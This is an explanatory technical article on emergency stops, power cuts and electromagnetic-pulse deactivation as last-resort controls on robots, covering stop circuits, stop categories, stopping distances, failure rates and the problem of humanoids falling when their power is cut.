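# Emergency stops and electromagnetic-pulse deactivation as last-resort controls on robots

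## What a last-resort stop has to do

A robot senses its surroundings, computes its next action and moves its body with motors. A wrong movement can crush a hand, knock a person down or drop a load on someone. Engineers therefore limit what the robot may do and fit some means of halting it when those limits fail. "Kill switch" is the everyday name for any means of disabling a machine immediately. The term covers a red button on a factory wall, a radio command that makes a drone land and, in principle, an electromagnetic pulse (EMP). An EMP is a short, strong burst of electromagnetic energy that induces voltages in a machine's wiring.

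Much of the safety practice in this field comes from industrial robots, which work where the public may not go. Part 2 of *Robotics* (2025), the current International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for industrial robot installations, does not cover service robots, household products or any place open to the public. A separate ISO standard, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers personal care robots, including their speed limits, force limits and emergency stops. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, lists restaurants, farming and delivery among the trades that historically did without robots and now use them. Many of the people who may need to stop a robot will have had no training on it.

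### What counts as a constraint

Some constraints are physical limits on the robot's speed, force and reach. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND suggest capping the speed of housekeeping robots, which might run into people, and the grip strength of robots that lift the elderly, which might pinch them. Industrial limits are numerical. IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machinery safety, explains that the 2025 standard distinguishes between contact that clamps a hand or another body part so that it cannot get away, and contact that only pushes a person, who can move aside. Pressure limits matter most where an edge is sharp, while force limits matter most where a broad surface, such as the robot's arm, makes the contact.

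Other constraints limit where a robot can go. A designer can keep an arm out of a forbidden zone with a steel block or with software that checks the arm's position against a stored boundary, and Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) provides for both methods. For mobile robots, Vermeer and his co-authors propose placing radio emitters around sites such as oil refineries and fitting every robot with a receiver that makes it keep its distance.

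An operator's instructions also constrain a robot, provided that the robot can identify who has the right to give them. The RAND paper therefore recommends an encrypted channel that only authorised controllers can use.

The newest constraints are written rules given to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use machine learning, describes systems in which such a model selects among a robot's skills. The owner can add rules to the text that the model receives, for example that the robot must never pick up a knife while a child is in the room. Unlike a steel block, a rule of this kind depends on the model's interpretation. The system has to recognise the knife and the child and connect both with the rule before it chooses an action.

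Software limits share some of this weakness. If a robot's estimate of its position is off by a metre, it can roll a metre into a forbidden zone without setting off an alarm, because its software computes that it is still outside. Such a robot is confused, meaning that its estimate of its surroundings, its instructions or its own condition is wrong and none of its systems detects the error.

### The order of defences

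The first defence against a harmful movement is the robot's own planning, which should steer round the child or refuse the order. The next is a runtime monitor, a separate system that checks the robot's behaviour as it runs and can stop or override it.

A sensor or monitor triggers a protective stop without anyone pressing anything. A pressure mat on the floor is a typical trigger. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of workplace rules, requires such a mat to detect a 30-kilogram weight on a disc 80 millimetres across and to respond within about a tenth of a second. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a more recent automatic response, in which a humanoid from Agility Robotics drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

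If the automatic defences fail, a person can use the emergency stop. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines this as a function that a single human action sets off to avert or reduce hazards to people, the machine or work in progress. It must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing protective functions such as the release of a trapped person. It stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists the forms it can take: a palm-operated button, a wire, a rope, a bar, a handle or an uncovered foot pedal.

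The designer must also ensure that nobody needs to weigh the consequences before pressing the stop. This is easy with a conveyor belt and much harder with a machine that flies or balances on two legs.

The next resort after an emergency stop is to cut the power directly, by opening the main switch or disconnecting the battery. The two overlap, since many emergency stops end by removing power, either at once or after a controlled halt. The last resort is to disable the robot from outside with an electromagnetic pulse or a microwave beam, which requires no working button, receiver or software on the robot. The single pulse that disables every machine in sight comes from fiction. In the film *The Matrix* (1999), the crew fire one at the machines that hunt them.

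Manual and external measures come last for two reasons. First, they depend on a person who is present, attentive and quick enough, which is why Leuze, a maker of safety sensors, ranks the emergency stop below technical safeguards and design changes. ISO likewise treats it as a complement to safeguards and forbids using it as a substitute. Second, they give little control over how the robot stops. A planner that detects a child can steer the robot around her and finish the job, and a protective stop can leave the robot standing with its motors holding it up. A power cut removes any grip or balance that depended on power. A person who fires a pulse has even less control over which circuit fails first and what the motors do in the meantime.

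The blunt measures are useful as a last resort because they depend less on the robot working correctly. Vermeer and his co-authors worry about an attacker who exploits one vulnerability common to many robots and sends them all malicious instructions. Such an attacker may control the planner, any monitor that runs on the same computer, and the radio channel the owner would use to order a halt. A switch wired straight into the power supply would still work. Microsoft likewise requires an emergency stop that is independent of the protective stop, so that one fault is less likely to disable both.

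### The five steps of any stop

Every one of these stops, from the pressure mat to the pulse, goes through the same five steps:

1. Someone or something notices that the robot is doing harm or is about to.
2. A person, or a program, decides to stop it.
3. The command travels to the part that must act, through a button, along a wire or over the air.
4. The hardware acts: a relay opens, a brake closes, a circuit fails.
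5. The machine reaches a safe state, a condition in which it no longer endangers anyone.

ISO divides emergency stop equipment into input, processing and output elements, which send the stop command and act on it. Someone nearby still has to notice the problem and decide to stop the robot.

A stop works only if all five steps work. Let p₁ be the probability that the first step succeeds, p₂ the probability that the second succeeds once the first has, and so on. The probability that the robot ends up safe is then the product p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅. This can never exceed the smallest of the five numbers, so an excellent brake cannot make up for a button that nobody can reach. Suppose, for illustration, that each step works 99 times in 100. The stop then works about 95 times in 100. If a poor radio link brings the third step down to 60 in 100, the stop works only about 58 times in 100, and perfecting the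 other four steps would raise that only to 60.

Each step also adds delay. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, covers three metres if a bystander takes two seconds to notice, decide and reach for the button. The hardware begins to act only after that.

In an August 2026 incident, a stop seems to have failed partway through. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) describes a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing that reportedly lost the connection to its remote control, toppled onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while several engineers tried to hold it down. Everyone present could see that something was wrong, and the staff plainly wanted to stop the robot, but they appeared to struggle to power it down. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes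 the behaviour to a technical malfunction and rejects the idea that the robot was acting independently. Both accounts rely on a short video and second-hand reports, and neither establishes whether the robot had its own stop button. If the remote was the only quick way to send the command, then regardless of how good the robot's shutdown hardware was, the stop failed at its third step.

A stop button on the robot's body does not need the radio link, but someone has to reach it. In *Equanimity in HRI*, a paper on household robots, Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya (2026) argue that users need a simple and reliable way to turn off a malfunctioning robot. They note that the button is on the back of the humanoid Pepper, just below the neck, and on the wheeled base of Tiago. Either button is easy to press when the robot is standing still, but if the robot is flailing, the user has to come within reach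 of its arms to press it.

The last step is to leave the robot in a safe condition, which stopping its motion does not guarantee. Leuze points out that a vertical axis without a brake can still drop after the compressed air that drove it is safely off. Vermeer and his co-authors make the same point about robots at large. A malfunctioning robot that wanders into a crowded square can halt and wait, but a drone has to come down somewhere. They propose a ranking for such cases: avoid people first, then critical infrastructure, and only then head for a place to shut down and await repair. The ranking is sensible, but a malfunctioning drone can follow it only if it can still detect people correctly and determine its position.

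### Three ways for a robot to be wrong

A robot can be wrong about its surroundings. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot told to find a cup and wash it. The gripper closes without the cup in it, perhaps because the position estimate was out of date. Unless another sensor confirms the grasp, the robot may go through the washing motions with an empty gripper. The same error would be harmful if it involved a person's hand instead of a cup. It also weakens any protective stop that uses the same camera, because the stop then relies on the same wrong information.

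A robot can be wrong about what someone asked it to do. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an analysis of Isaac Asimov's robot stories for computing professionals, cites a story in which someone orders a robot to pull a bar "firmly". The robot is far stronger than that person, so it bends the bar and ruins the control mechanism. A robot that takes a forged command for its owner's makes a similar mistake. In both cases, every sensor may be working and every movement may be accurate, so an automatic monitor has little to detect. Often only a person who knows what the order meant can notice the mistake.

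A robot can also be wrong about its own condition. On 7 September 2026, during a test in the Chinese city of Shaoxing, a humanoid kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand; he dodged a second kick and was unhurt. According to *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, the developers blamed either a fault in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor. That explanation is uncertain, because Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), which relies on Reuters, adds that the robot finished with something like a bow or a martial-arts pose, which would also fit a rehearsed routine that ran while a man stood too close. If the developers are right, the case shows a problem with any stop that the robot itself has to carry out. A robot with false joint readings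 may respond to an order to hold still by correcting errors that do not exist, and so keep moving.

The early picture of this last problem is Asimov's short story "Runaround" (March 1942), the first to print his Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. In the story, two men on Mercury need selenium to stay alive, and they send a robot named Speedy to fetch it from a pool beside which there is a danger to the robot. They give the order casually, so it has little force, and Speedy's makers had strengthened the law of self-protection because the robot was expensive. Speedy advances until the danger is close enough for self-protection to outweigh the order, then retreats until the order outweighs self-protection again.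 As Clarke describes it, Speedy ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two are equal.

Speedy's case only loosely resembles a faulty sensor, because the laws are working as their makers intended. But the problem is still inside the robot, since Speedy perceives the danger accurately and has received the order intact. Nothing in the robot detects the problem. Clarke proposes programming robots to recognise a deadlock and break it arbitrarily, for instance by moving a short way in any direction and computing again. Speedy has no such check, and the deadlock also prevents it from obeying when the men order it to come back. One of them finally walks out into the lethal heat, so that the law against letting a human come to harm outweighs the other two. A switch that cut Speedy's power would have bypassed the deadlock, but it would also have left the men without their selenium.

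## How an emergency stop removes power

A switch that cuts a robot's power works regardless of what the robot's programs are doing, as long as nothing between the switch and the motors depends on those programs. The usual circuit needs only a few simple parts to meet this condition. Pressing a button interrupts a current, which trips a safety relay. The motor drives then stop producing torque, and brakes close on the joints.

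### From the button to the motor

An emergency stop has normally closed contacts, so current flows through them until someone presses the button. The motors can run only while that current flows. Pressing the button interrupts the current and stops the robot, and so does a broken wire, a loose plug or a dead power supply. Stops that happen when nothing is wrong with the robot's behaviour are called false trips. They interrupt work, but they also lead someone to repair the fault. If the button instead closed a contact when pressed, as a doorbell does, a broken wire would have no visible effect until someone pressed the button and the robot kept running.

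Contacts can also stick when a surge of current melts their surfaces together, and a weak spring may not pull them apart. According to Leuze's *E-Stop*, the button must therefore have positive-opening contacts, which a rigid part pushes apart using the force of the hand. The button also latches, so it stays down after the person lets go. The International Electrotechnical Commission's current standard for emergency stop buttons excludes devices without a mechanical latch (IEC, 2026). Control Design's *How to design emergency stops for machine uptime and operator safety* explains that a person has to rotate the usual kind of button to release it.

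Normally closed wiring does not protect against a short circuit. If something crushes the cable so that its two conductors touch, current can bypass the button, and pressing it has no effect. Higher-grade circuits therefore have two channels. One button contains two sets of contacts, each with its own wires, and either set can stop the robot alone. Leuze notes that a single channel may be enough for the lowest grade that an emergency stop should meet.

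Both channels end at a safety relay, a small unit that keeps its outputs on only while both inputs are live. According to a manual for one such module on ManualsLib, pressing the button cuts the inputs, and the module then switches off its outputs within its response time, which stops the motor. The module turns its outputs back on only when the inputs are live again and it receives a start signal. Some of the module's settings require the inputs to come on within a set time of each other, which can reveal a stuck channel. Larger installations use a safety controller, which does the same job for many buttons and sensors. It runs a small, certified program that is separate from the one that plans the robot's movements.

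The relay's outputs traditionally operate contactors, which are heavy-duty switches in the motor's power supply. Many current drives instead have an input called Safe Torque Off (STO). A drive turns a motor by switching transistors on and off in a precise order, and STO blocks the signals that switch them, so the motor can't produce torque. In Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, an engineer at Mitsubishi Electric explains that STO makes the contactors unnecessary and that restarting is faster because the drive stays powered.

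After an emergency stop, a motor may be unable to turn while its drive still carries a dangerous voltage. Leuze distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends a dangerous movement, from an emergency switching-off, which cuts the flow of energy. A technician still has to isolate a stopped robot from its electrical supply before opening it. ISO adds that an emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start-up.

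Without torque, a moving joint can keep moving and a raised arm sags, so robot arms commonly have spring-applied brakes. A spring presses the brake shut, and an electromagnet holds it open while current flows, so the brake closes whenever the power fails. On the MachineMotion controller, an emergency stop cuts power to the brakes, which then lock the axis, according to its manual on Manuals.online.

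Other parts may have to keep their power. ISO's example is a magnetic chuck, which grips a workpiece magnetically and could release it if the current failed. A robot that carries a load with an electromagnet or a suction cup has the same problem. The problem is harder for a robot that balances on two legs, because it falls without power.

No step in this chain depends on the robot's planning software. The MachineMotion manual explains that the user's program keeps running in the background after an emergency stop, but no drive engages, so the machine stays still whatever commands the program issues. If the button instead stopped the motors through the robot's main computer, a crashed program would disable the stop, and a bug could delay it. The computer still needs a signal that the power is off. In the arrangement that Control Design describes, safety devices physically remove the power,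 and the control system only receives this signal, which it uses to prepare the recovery.

### Stop categories

The electrical standard for machines, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The current edition (IEC, 2016) reorganised the clause on control functions and included requirements for Safe Torque Off (STO). Drive makers have built functions that match the stop categories. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* equates STO with category 0 and SS1-t, a timed form of Safe Stop 1, with category 1.

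| Stop category | What happens | Drive function | Permitted as an emergency stop by ISO 13850? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once; the machine coasts, or its brakes stop it | Safe Torque Off (STO) | Yes |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control and lose power once it is still | Safe Stop 1 (SS1) | Yes |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control and keep their power | Safe Stop 2 (SS2) | No |

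Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* reports that until its 2002 revision, NFPA 79, the American standard for industrial machinery, allowed only category 0 emergency stops, which cut power immediately. After an immediate power cut, the machine keeps moving until friction stops it, which can make an injury worse, and the jolt can throw its internal mechanisms out of sync. A category 1 stop uses the motors as brakes and can bring the mechanism to a safe position before cutting power.

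ISO leaves the choice between categories 0 and 1 to the risk assessment, and manufacturers choose differently. According to Hyundai Robotics' *Stop*, the emergency stop button on the company's Hi6 controller triggers category 0 and all other safety inputs trigger category 1. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* puts emergency stops in category 1. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes arms whose emergency stop button the installer can set to either category. Cutting power immediately is simple and leaves little to go wrong on a light arm with strong brakes, but a heavy machine that would otherwise coast for several metres benefits more from powered braking.

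A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a single error in the control system could set the robot moving while someone is leaning over it. This is a good reason not to use it for emergency stops. It is better suited to protective stops, where work can resume quickly once the person moves away, and Doosan Robotics offers it for that purpose. ISO's system allows exceptions to the rule against category 2 emergency stops, because a standard for one type of machine takes precedence over the general standard where they differ.

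### Holding position or cutting the battery

*NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes two emergency stops on NimbRo, a University of Bonn robot that copies the movements of a distant operator wearing a headset and an exoskeleton. The robot weighs about 140 kilograms and has two arms and a movable head on a wheeled base. A wireless button triggers the software stop, which keeps the arms and head powered so that they hold their positions, but cuts power to the base so that a person can push the robot away. A button on the robot's body triggers the hardware stop, which disconnects the battery and shuts down the motors, sensors and control computer together.

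The software stop is gentler because the arms do not sag and a helper can move them by hand in teaching mode. But it works only if the arm controllers are working and their joint readings are correct. Because the arm motors stay powered, it resembles a category 2 stop and probably would not qualify as an emergency stop under the ISO standard, although the Bonn team calls it one. The hardware stop works without a controller or joint readings, but the robot can no longer sense anything or report its own condition, so people nearby have to work out by eye what went wrong.

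The operator's station has a similar pair of software and hardware stops to protect the person inside the exoskeleton. The software stop makes the exoskeleton's arms hold their position, and the hardware stop cuts power to the arms so that mechanical brakes lock every joint.

Some robots have no hardware stop. AutoRally is a one-fifth-scale electric truck that researchers at Georgia Tech built for experiments in fast autonomous driving. It is about a metre long, weighs almost 22 kilograms and has a top speed of 90 kilometres per hour. Goldfain, Drews and colleagues (2018) state in *AutoRally* that the truck lacks a true emergency stop, which would disconnect power from the motors, because such a system would not fit the vehicle's limits on size, cost and power.

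AutoRally has three other layers of protection. A relay on the truck disconnects the throttle signal when the operator commands it from a radio transmitter or when the radio signal fails. A switch on the same transmitter returns control to the human driver. A software message called a runstop disables autonomous driving, and one button can send it to every AutoRally truck within radio range. The runstop depends on the program that passes driving commands to the truck's motor and steering, while the relay and the switch bypass the truck's main computer.

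The relay also fails safely if the truck loses power, because it passes the throttle signal only while powered. But it interrupts only the signal and leaves the motor's electronic speed controller live, so what the wheels do next depends on how that controller treats a missing signal. If the controller failed with the motor at full power, the operator could still steer and use the front brakes, but could not disconnect the motor. Goldfain and colleagues report that in practice the three layers let an operator disable motion and take over without delay. This compromise is reasonable for a small truck on a research track, but it would be much harder to defend on a delivery robot that shares a pavement with pedestrians.

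### How far the robot travels before it stops

A robot moves at full speed until the stop takes effect and then slows down. If it travels at speed v, the total delay is t and the brakes slow it at a rate a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

If a person needs one second to react and press the button, and the relay and drive need another tenth of a second, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.65 metres before it starts to brake. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels another 0.56 metres before stopping, for a total of about 2.2 metres.

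Three-quarters of that distance comes from the delay. Pressing the button half a second sooner would shorten it by 75 centimetres, compared with 28 for brakes twice as strong. Brakes matter more at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 3 metres per second, the same robot needs about 5.6 metres to stop, of which 2.25 are braking. If a category 0 stop leaves the robot to coast from its original speed, and friction slows it at only 0.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance rises from 2.2 metres to 3.9. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the machine's working area until it has finished coasting. For the legged robot RBQ, Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground and more on slopes or uneven floors.

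A near-accident in a dance studio suggests that one second is optimistic for the person pressing the button. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of professional dancers who improvised with two robot arms of the same make as NimbRo's. Each arm had its own emergency stop button and a team member whose job was to press it. During a test, the team replayed on one arm a movement recorded on the other, which stood in different surroundings. A dancer was resting on cushions beside the arm replaying the movement.

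Over about ten seconds the people in the room grew uneasy. They glanced at one another and shifted position, and one stood up with a worried noise, but nobody spoke. Then the arm changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs. According to the video's time stamps, the button operator pressed the button about two seconds later, when the arm was already close to the dancer's thigh. The operator had been watching closely from the start, with her hand over the button. If the person took two seconds to react instead of one, the robot in the calculation above would need 3.7 metres.

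An operator pressed the emergency stop for one of two robot arms. The power went off and the arm froze with a loud clunk, but she still thought, "my God, I haven't pressed it properly". Benford and colleagues take this as a reason to practise with the button beforehand. The other arm, which had a separate button, kept moving. ISO allows separate buttons for separate machines or sections, provided that anyone at a button can tell which machinery it stops. Otherwise, a bystander who presses the nearest red button in a room with several robots may stop the wrong one.

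Leuze cites a European standard for packaging machines under which nobody should have to walk more than five metres to reach an emergency stop button. At 1.5 metres per second, that walk takes more than three seconds. This delay is tolerable for a packaging machine because it stays in place, but a mobile robot moving at the same speed can travel five metres in that time.

### How often the stop itself fails

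The most serious failures in a stop circuit leave the robot running when someone presses the button. Engineers call these dangerous failures and state their frequency as a probability of dangerous failure per hour. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades circuits by this number into performance levels (PL) from a, the weakest, to e. Parallel standards from the IEC use safety integrity levels (SIL).

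| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | PL e | SIL 3 |

Under ISO 13849-1, the grade depends not only on the number but also on how the designer has arranged the channels, how well the circuit detects its own faults and what protects the channels from failing together. The standard calls the possible arrangements "categories", so a data sheet may list a stop as "Cat. 4", which is unrelated to stop categories 0 to 2. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from the German accident insurers, describes the latest edition as a complete revision.

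Leuze recommends at least PL c for an emergency stop. Doosan Robotics reports a higher level, PL e and SIL 3, for its manual emergency stop, with 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 35 million hours. Its automatic protective stop is in PL d and SIL 2, with 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, about six times the emergency stop's rate.

Low rates like these usually depend on having two channels. Suppose that each channel fails dangerously at a rate λ per hour and that nobody discovers a failure until the next test, T hours after the last one. The chance that one channel fails between tests is about λT, so the chance that both fail independently is about (λT)². Dividing by T gives a rate of λ²T per hour. But some events disable both channels together. Water gets into the box, heat damages both relays, or a forklift crushes both cables. These are common-cause failures,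 and the symbol β stands for the fraction of a channel's failures that have such a cause. The rate for the whole circuit is then approximately

PFH = (1 − β)²λ²T + βλ

The first term covers two separate failures, and βλ covers failures with a common cause. If λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, the circuit is tested every 4,000 hours and β is 2 per cent, separate failures contribute 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and common causes contribute 2 × 10⁻⁸, about five times as much. The total is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the second channel makes the circuit about 40 times safer than a single channel would. If there were no common causes, it would be 250 times safer.

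More frequent testing cannot recover the difference. If the owner tests every month instead of every year, the contribution from separate failures drops to a twelfth, but the total only falls from 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁸. Using better components to halve λ cuts separate failures to a quarter but common-cause failures only to a half, so common causes make up an even larger share of what remains. Common causes dominate whenever λT is smaller than about β, which in this example means tests less than about 21,000 running hours apart. In that range, the designer gains most by making the channels less alike and less exposed to the same events, for instance by running the cables along different routes or using relays of different makes.

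In a large fleet, some emergency stops will fail even if the failure rate is very low. If 10,000 robots each run for 4,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for 40 million hours. At 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the range of PL d, the stop would fail on 4 to 40 robots a year. At the highest failure rate allowed in PL c, it would fail on 120, and at the rate Doosan Robotics gives for its emergency stop, on about one.

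A failed emergency stop does harm only if someone needs it before anyone finds the fault. Suppose that 40 stops fail each year and that people need each robot's stop once in ten years. If owners test the button once a year, a fault stays hidden for six months on average, and about two people a year will press a button that does nothing. If they test it at the start of each 16-hour working day, this should happen about once in 125 years. Daily testing takes little effort, and in this example it reduces the risk far more than moving up one performance level would.

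These rates describe random component faults. They leave out design mistakes, such as a button wired to the wrong relay, and practical problems, such as a pallet blocking the button.

### What the stop still needs from the robot

A category 0 stop through a hard-wired circuit works independently of the robot's understanding, so the motors lose torque even if the robot has mistaken a child for furniture, accepted a forged order or lost track of its own joints. The circuit also can't use any correct information the robot has, so it freezes the robot wherever it is. If an arm has pinned someone against a wall, brakes that lock the joints may keep that person pinned.

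A category 1 stop depends more on the robot, because its ordinary control system often controls the braking. Schneider Electric states that in its drives this controlled phase is not safety-relevant. In an SS1-t stop, the protection comes from a timer that starts when the stop command arrives. When the time is up, STO removes the torque, whether or not the machine has slowed down. A robot with a false speed reading can therefore brake badly, or not at all, but only until the timer runs out. The robot in the earlier calculation needs 0.75 seconds to brake from 1.5 metres per second, so its timer must last at least that long. If the braking failed completely, the robot would travel 1.1 metres in that time instead of 0.56, and would still be moving at full speed when STO removed the torque.

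Resetting the button lets the robot's software move it again, but the software's map, instructions or sensor readings may be as wrong as before. ISO therefore requires the machine's instructions for use to include an inspection before anyone resets the button.

NimbRo's automatic restarts show why a person should control the reset. The robot's arms have their own safety systems, which stop them if, for instance, they hit something at speed. Touching the robot during a competition run would have ended the run, so Lenz and colleagues modified the arms' firmware to let a monitoring program restart them automatically. The restarted arms move gradually towards the operator's current pose, because the operator may have moved while they were stopped. The control computer can also recover without help. If it hangs, as it did once in testing, an external watchdog timer that the software must keep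 resetting forces a reboot, and the robot is back in operation in less than a minute.

These measures make sense for a robot with an attentive human operator, who can see what the arms hit and steer them away. An autonomous robot that mistook a person's leg for a table leg would restart, push again and stop again. NimbRo's arms do not restart while someone is pressing the manual emergency stop, and an autonomous robot with automatic recovery would need the same exception.

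## Robots that fall when their power is cut

Cutting the power to a robot arm on a fixed base usually leaves it motionless, because brakes hold its joints. A walking humanoid falls over when it loses power, because its motors have to keep correcting its balance. Even a humanoid standing still can fall, since its knees and hips buckle when the motors stop holding them. "Power off" is therefore not a safe state for a humanoid, and its designer has to find another one.

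Engineers call a robot dynamically stable if it falls when its power is cut. ISO is drafting a safety standard for these robots and uses the phrase "actively controlled stability" for those that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers robots that walk on two or four legs or balance on wheels. A four-wheeled cart, by contrast, is statically stable, which means it stays upright without power as long as its centre of mass is above the area between its wheels.

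A robot that cannot topple can still be dangerous without power if it drops its load or its arm sinks. ManualsLib's *Tools/workpieces*, from a manual for industrial robots, requires grippers to keep hold of a workpiece when the power fails. According to Mecademic's *Safety*, three joints on the company's arms have no holding brakes, so a syringe needle or a soldering iron could slowly sink onto the operator. Even when a vertical axis has a brake, it slides down when someone releases the brake, so the operator should first prop it up with a stand, according to ManualsOnline's *Using the Robot Safely*.

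Spring-applied brakes and spring-closed grippers can solve most of these problems. They help a two-legged robot less, because it can topple even with every joint locked.

### How hard a humanoid falls

The simplest model treats the robot as a uniform, rigid rod that tips over without its foot slipping. If the rod has mass m and height L, its centre of mass starts at a height of L/2, so the fall releases the energy

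E = mgL/2

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. All of this energy goes into rotation about the foot. The moment of inertia of a rod about its end is mL²/3, so

½(mL²/3)ω² = mgL/2

where ω is the speed of rotation as the rod reaches the floor. This gives ω² = 3g/L, and the top of the rod, at a distance L from the foot, is then moving at

v = ωL = √(3gL)

A 70-kilogram body 1.7 metres tall that topples like a uniform rigid rod releases about 580 joules, and its top hits the ground at about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres per hour). A stone dropped from the same height would land at 5.8 metres per second. The top of the rod moves faster because the rest of the rod pushes it down in addition to gravity.

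Some current robots are much heavier. InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026) lists Digit 5, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, at 1.8 metres tall and 128.8 kilograms. In the same model, Digit 5 would release about 1,140 joules when it fell. The top of its body would hit the ground only slightly faster, at 7.3 metres per second, because this speed depends on height, not weight.

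A rod 1.7 metres tall, starting at rest with a five-degree lean, takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor. A robot of that height can hit anyone within 1.7 metres, and a bystander who needs a second to react has almost no time to step aside. An electromagnetic pulse that disabled a humanoid's motors would make it fall just as a power cut does. A drone that loses power can fall much further.

The model leaves out several things that change the result. A real robot has joints, so it usually crumples instead of tipping over in one piece, and friction in its gears absorbs some of the energy. Its feet may slip. If it was walking at 1.5 metres per second, it has another 79 joules of kinetic energy. The robot hits a standing person partway through its fall. When the rod has tipped by 45 degrees, its top is moving at 3.8 metres per second and it has released 29 per cent of the energy. Someone lying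 on the floor can be hit with all of it. The injury depends on which part of the robot hits which part of the body, and on whether the person can get out from under it.

Safety engineer Michele Silva warns in a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report, carried by Mint, that a humanoid that loses power can "fall over and crush you". Humanoid makers told the newspaper they knew of no serious injury or death caused by one of the robots. This is only mildly reassuring, because few humanoids have yet worked close to people.

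### Stopping on two feet

The gentlest alternative is to halt the robot and leave it standing. The controller can slow the body by shifting its weight if both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, the controller must first put it down in the right place. Once the robot is still, the motors must keep it upright until someone arrives. Throughout the stop, the robot needs its battery, its leg motors, its joint and orientation sensors, and the program that turns their readings into motor commands.

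The right place for the foot depends on the robot's speed. In a standard simplified model, a robot whose centre of mass is at height h and moving at speed v can come to rest by placing its foot a distance

x = v√(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass. Engineers call this the capture point. With the centre of mass at 0.85 metres, the distance is 44 centimetres at 1.5 metres per second, which is an ordinary step. At 3 metres per second it is 88 centimetres, and a robot that cannot step that far needs several steps to stop.

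*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines V(x) as the probability that a robot in state x will stop safely, meaning that its stopping program brings it to a stable standing posture within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint forced past its limit. A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.95, so a better stopping program makes more states stoppable. Sun and colleagues estimate V with a neural network trained on simulated stops, and they have run it on a real Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid. They limit the estimate to a known task and environment.

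Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a single program to stop the G1 whatever it was doing. They tested it on a simulated G1, starting from 179,650 poses and movements taken from recordings of people. The robot stopped safely on its feet in 96.4 per cent of cases. The success rate stayed above 94 per cent at speeds below 2 metres per second, and the limit of what the robot could recover from was around 2 to 3 metres per second.

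Because some stops will fail, Long and colleagues added two estimates of whether the robot can still stop. If either is unfavourable, the robot no longer tries to stay standing and switches its motors to damping, so that they resist movement and soften the fall. The combined rule allowed a stop in 3.89 per cent of the cases where it would have failed, and 99.78 per cent of the stops it allowed succeeded. If both rates describe the same simulated runs, the rule also blocked about a third of the stops that would have worked. In those cases the robot would have fallen when it could have stayed on its feet, putting anyone standing beside it at risk.

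### Sitting, folding, locking and wheels

A robot can also lower itself before it loses power. A seated or kneeling robot has less distance to fall and may be statically stable. If sitting halves the height of Digit 5's centre of mass, the energy of a later fall also halves, to about 570 joules. The robot needs working legs and a working balance controller only for the second or two that sitting takes.

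Agility Robotics adopted this approach after a problem with earlier versions of Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but Digit fell whenever it had trouble communicating with the controller. They next put a safety controller on board the robot and added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling. Agility still kept its working robots behind physical barriers.

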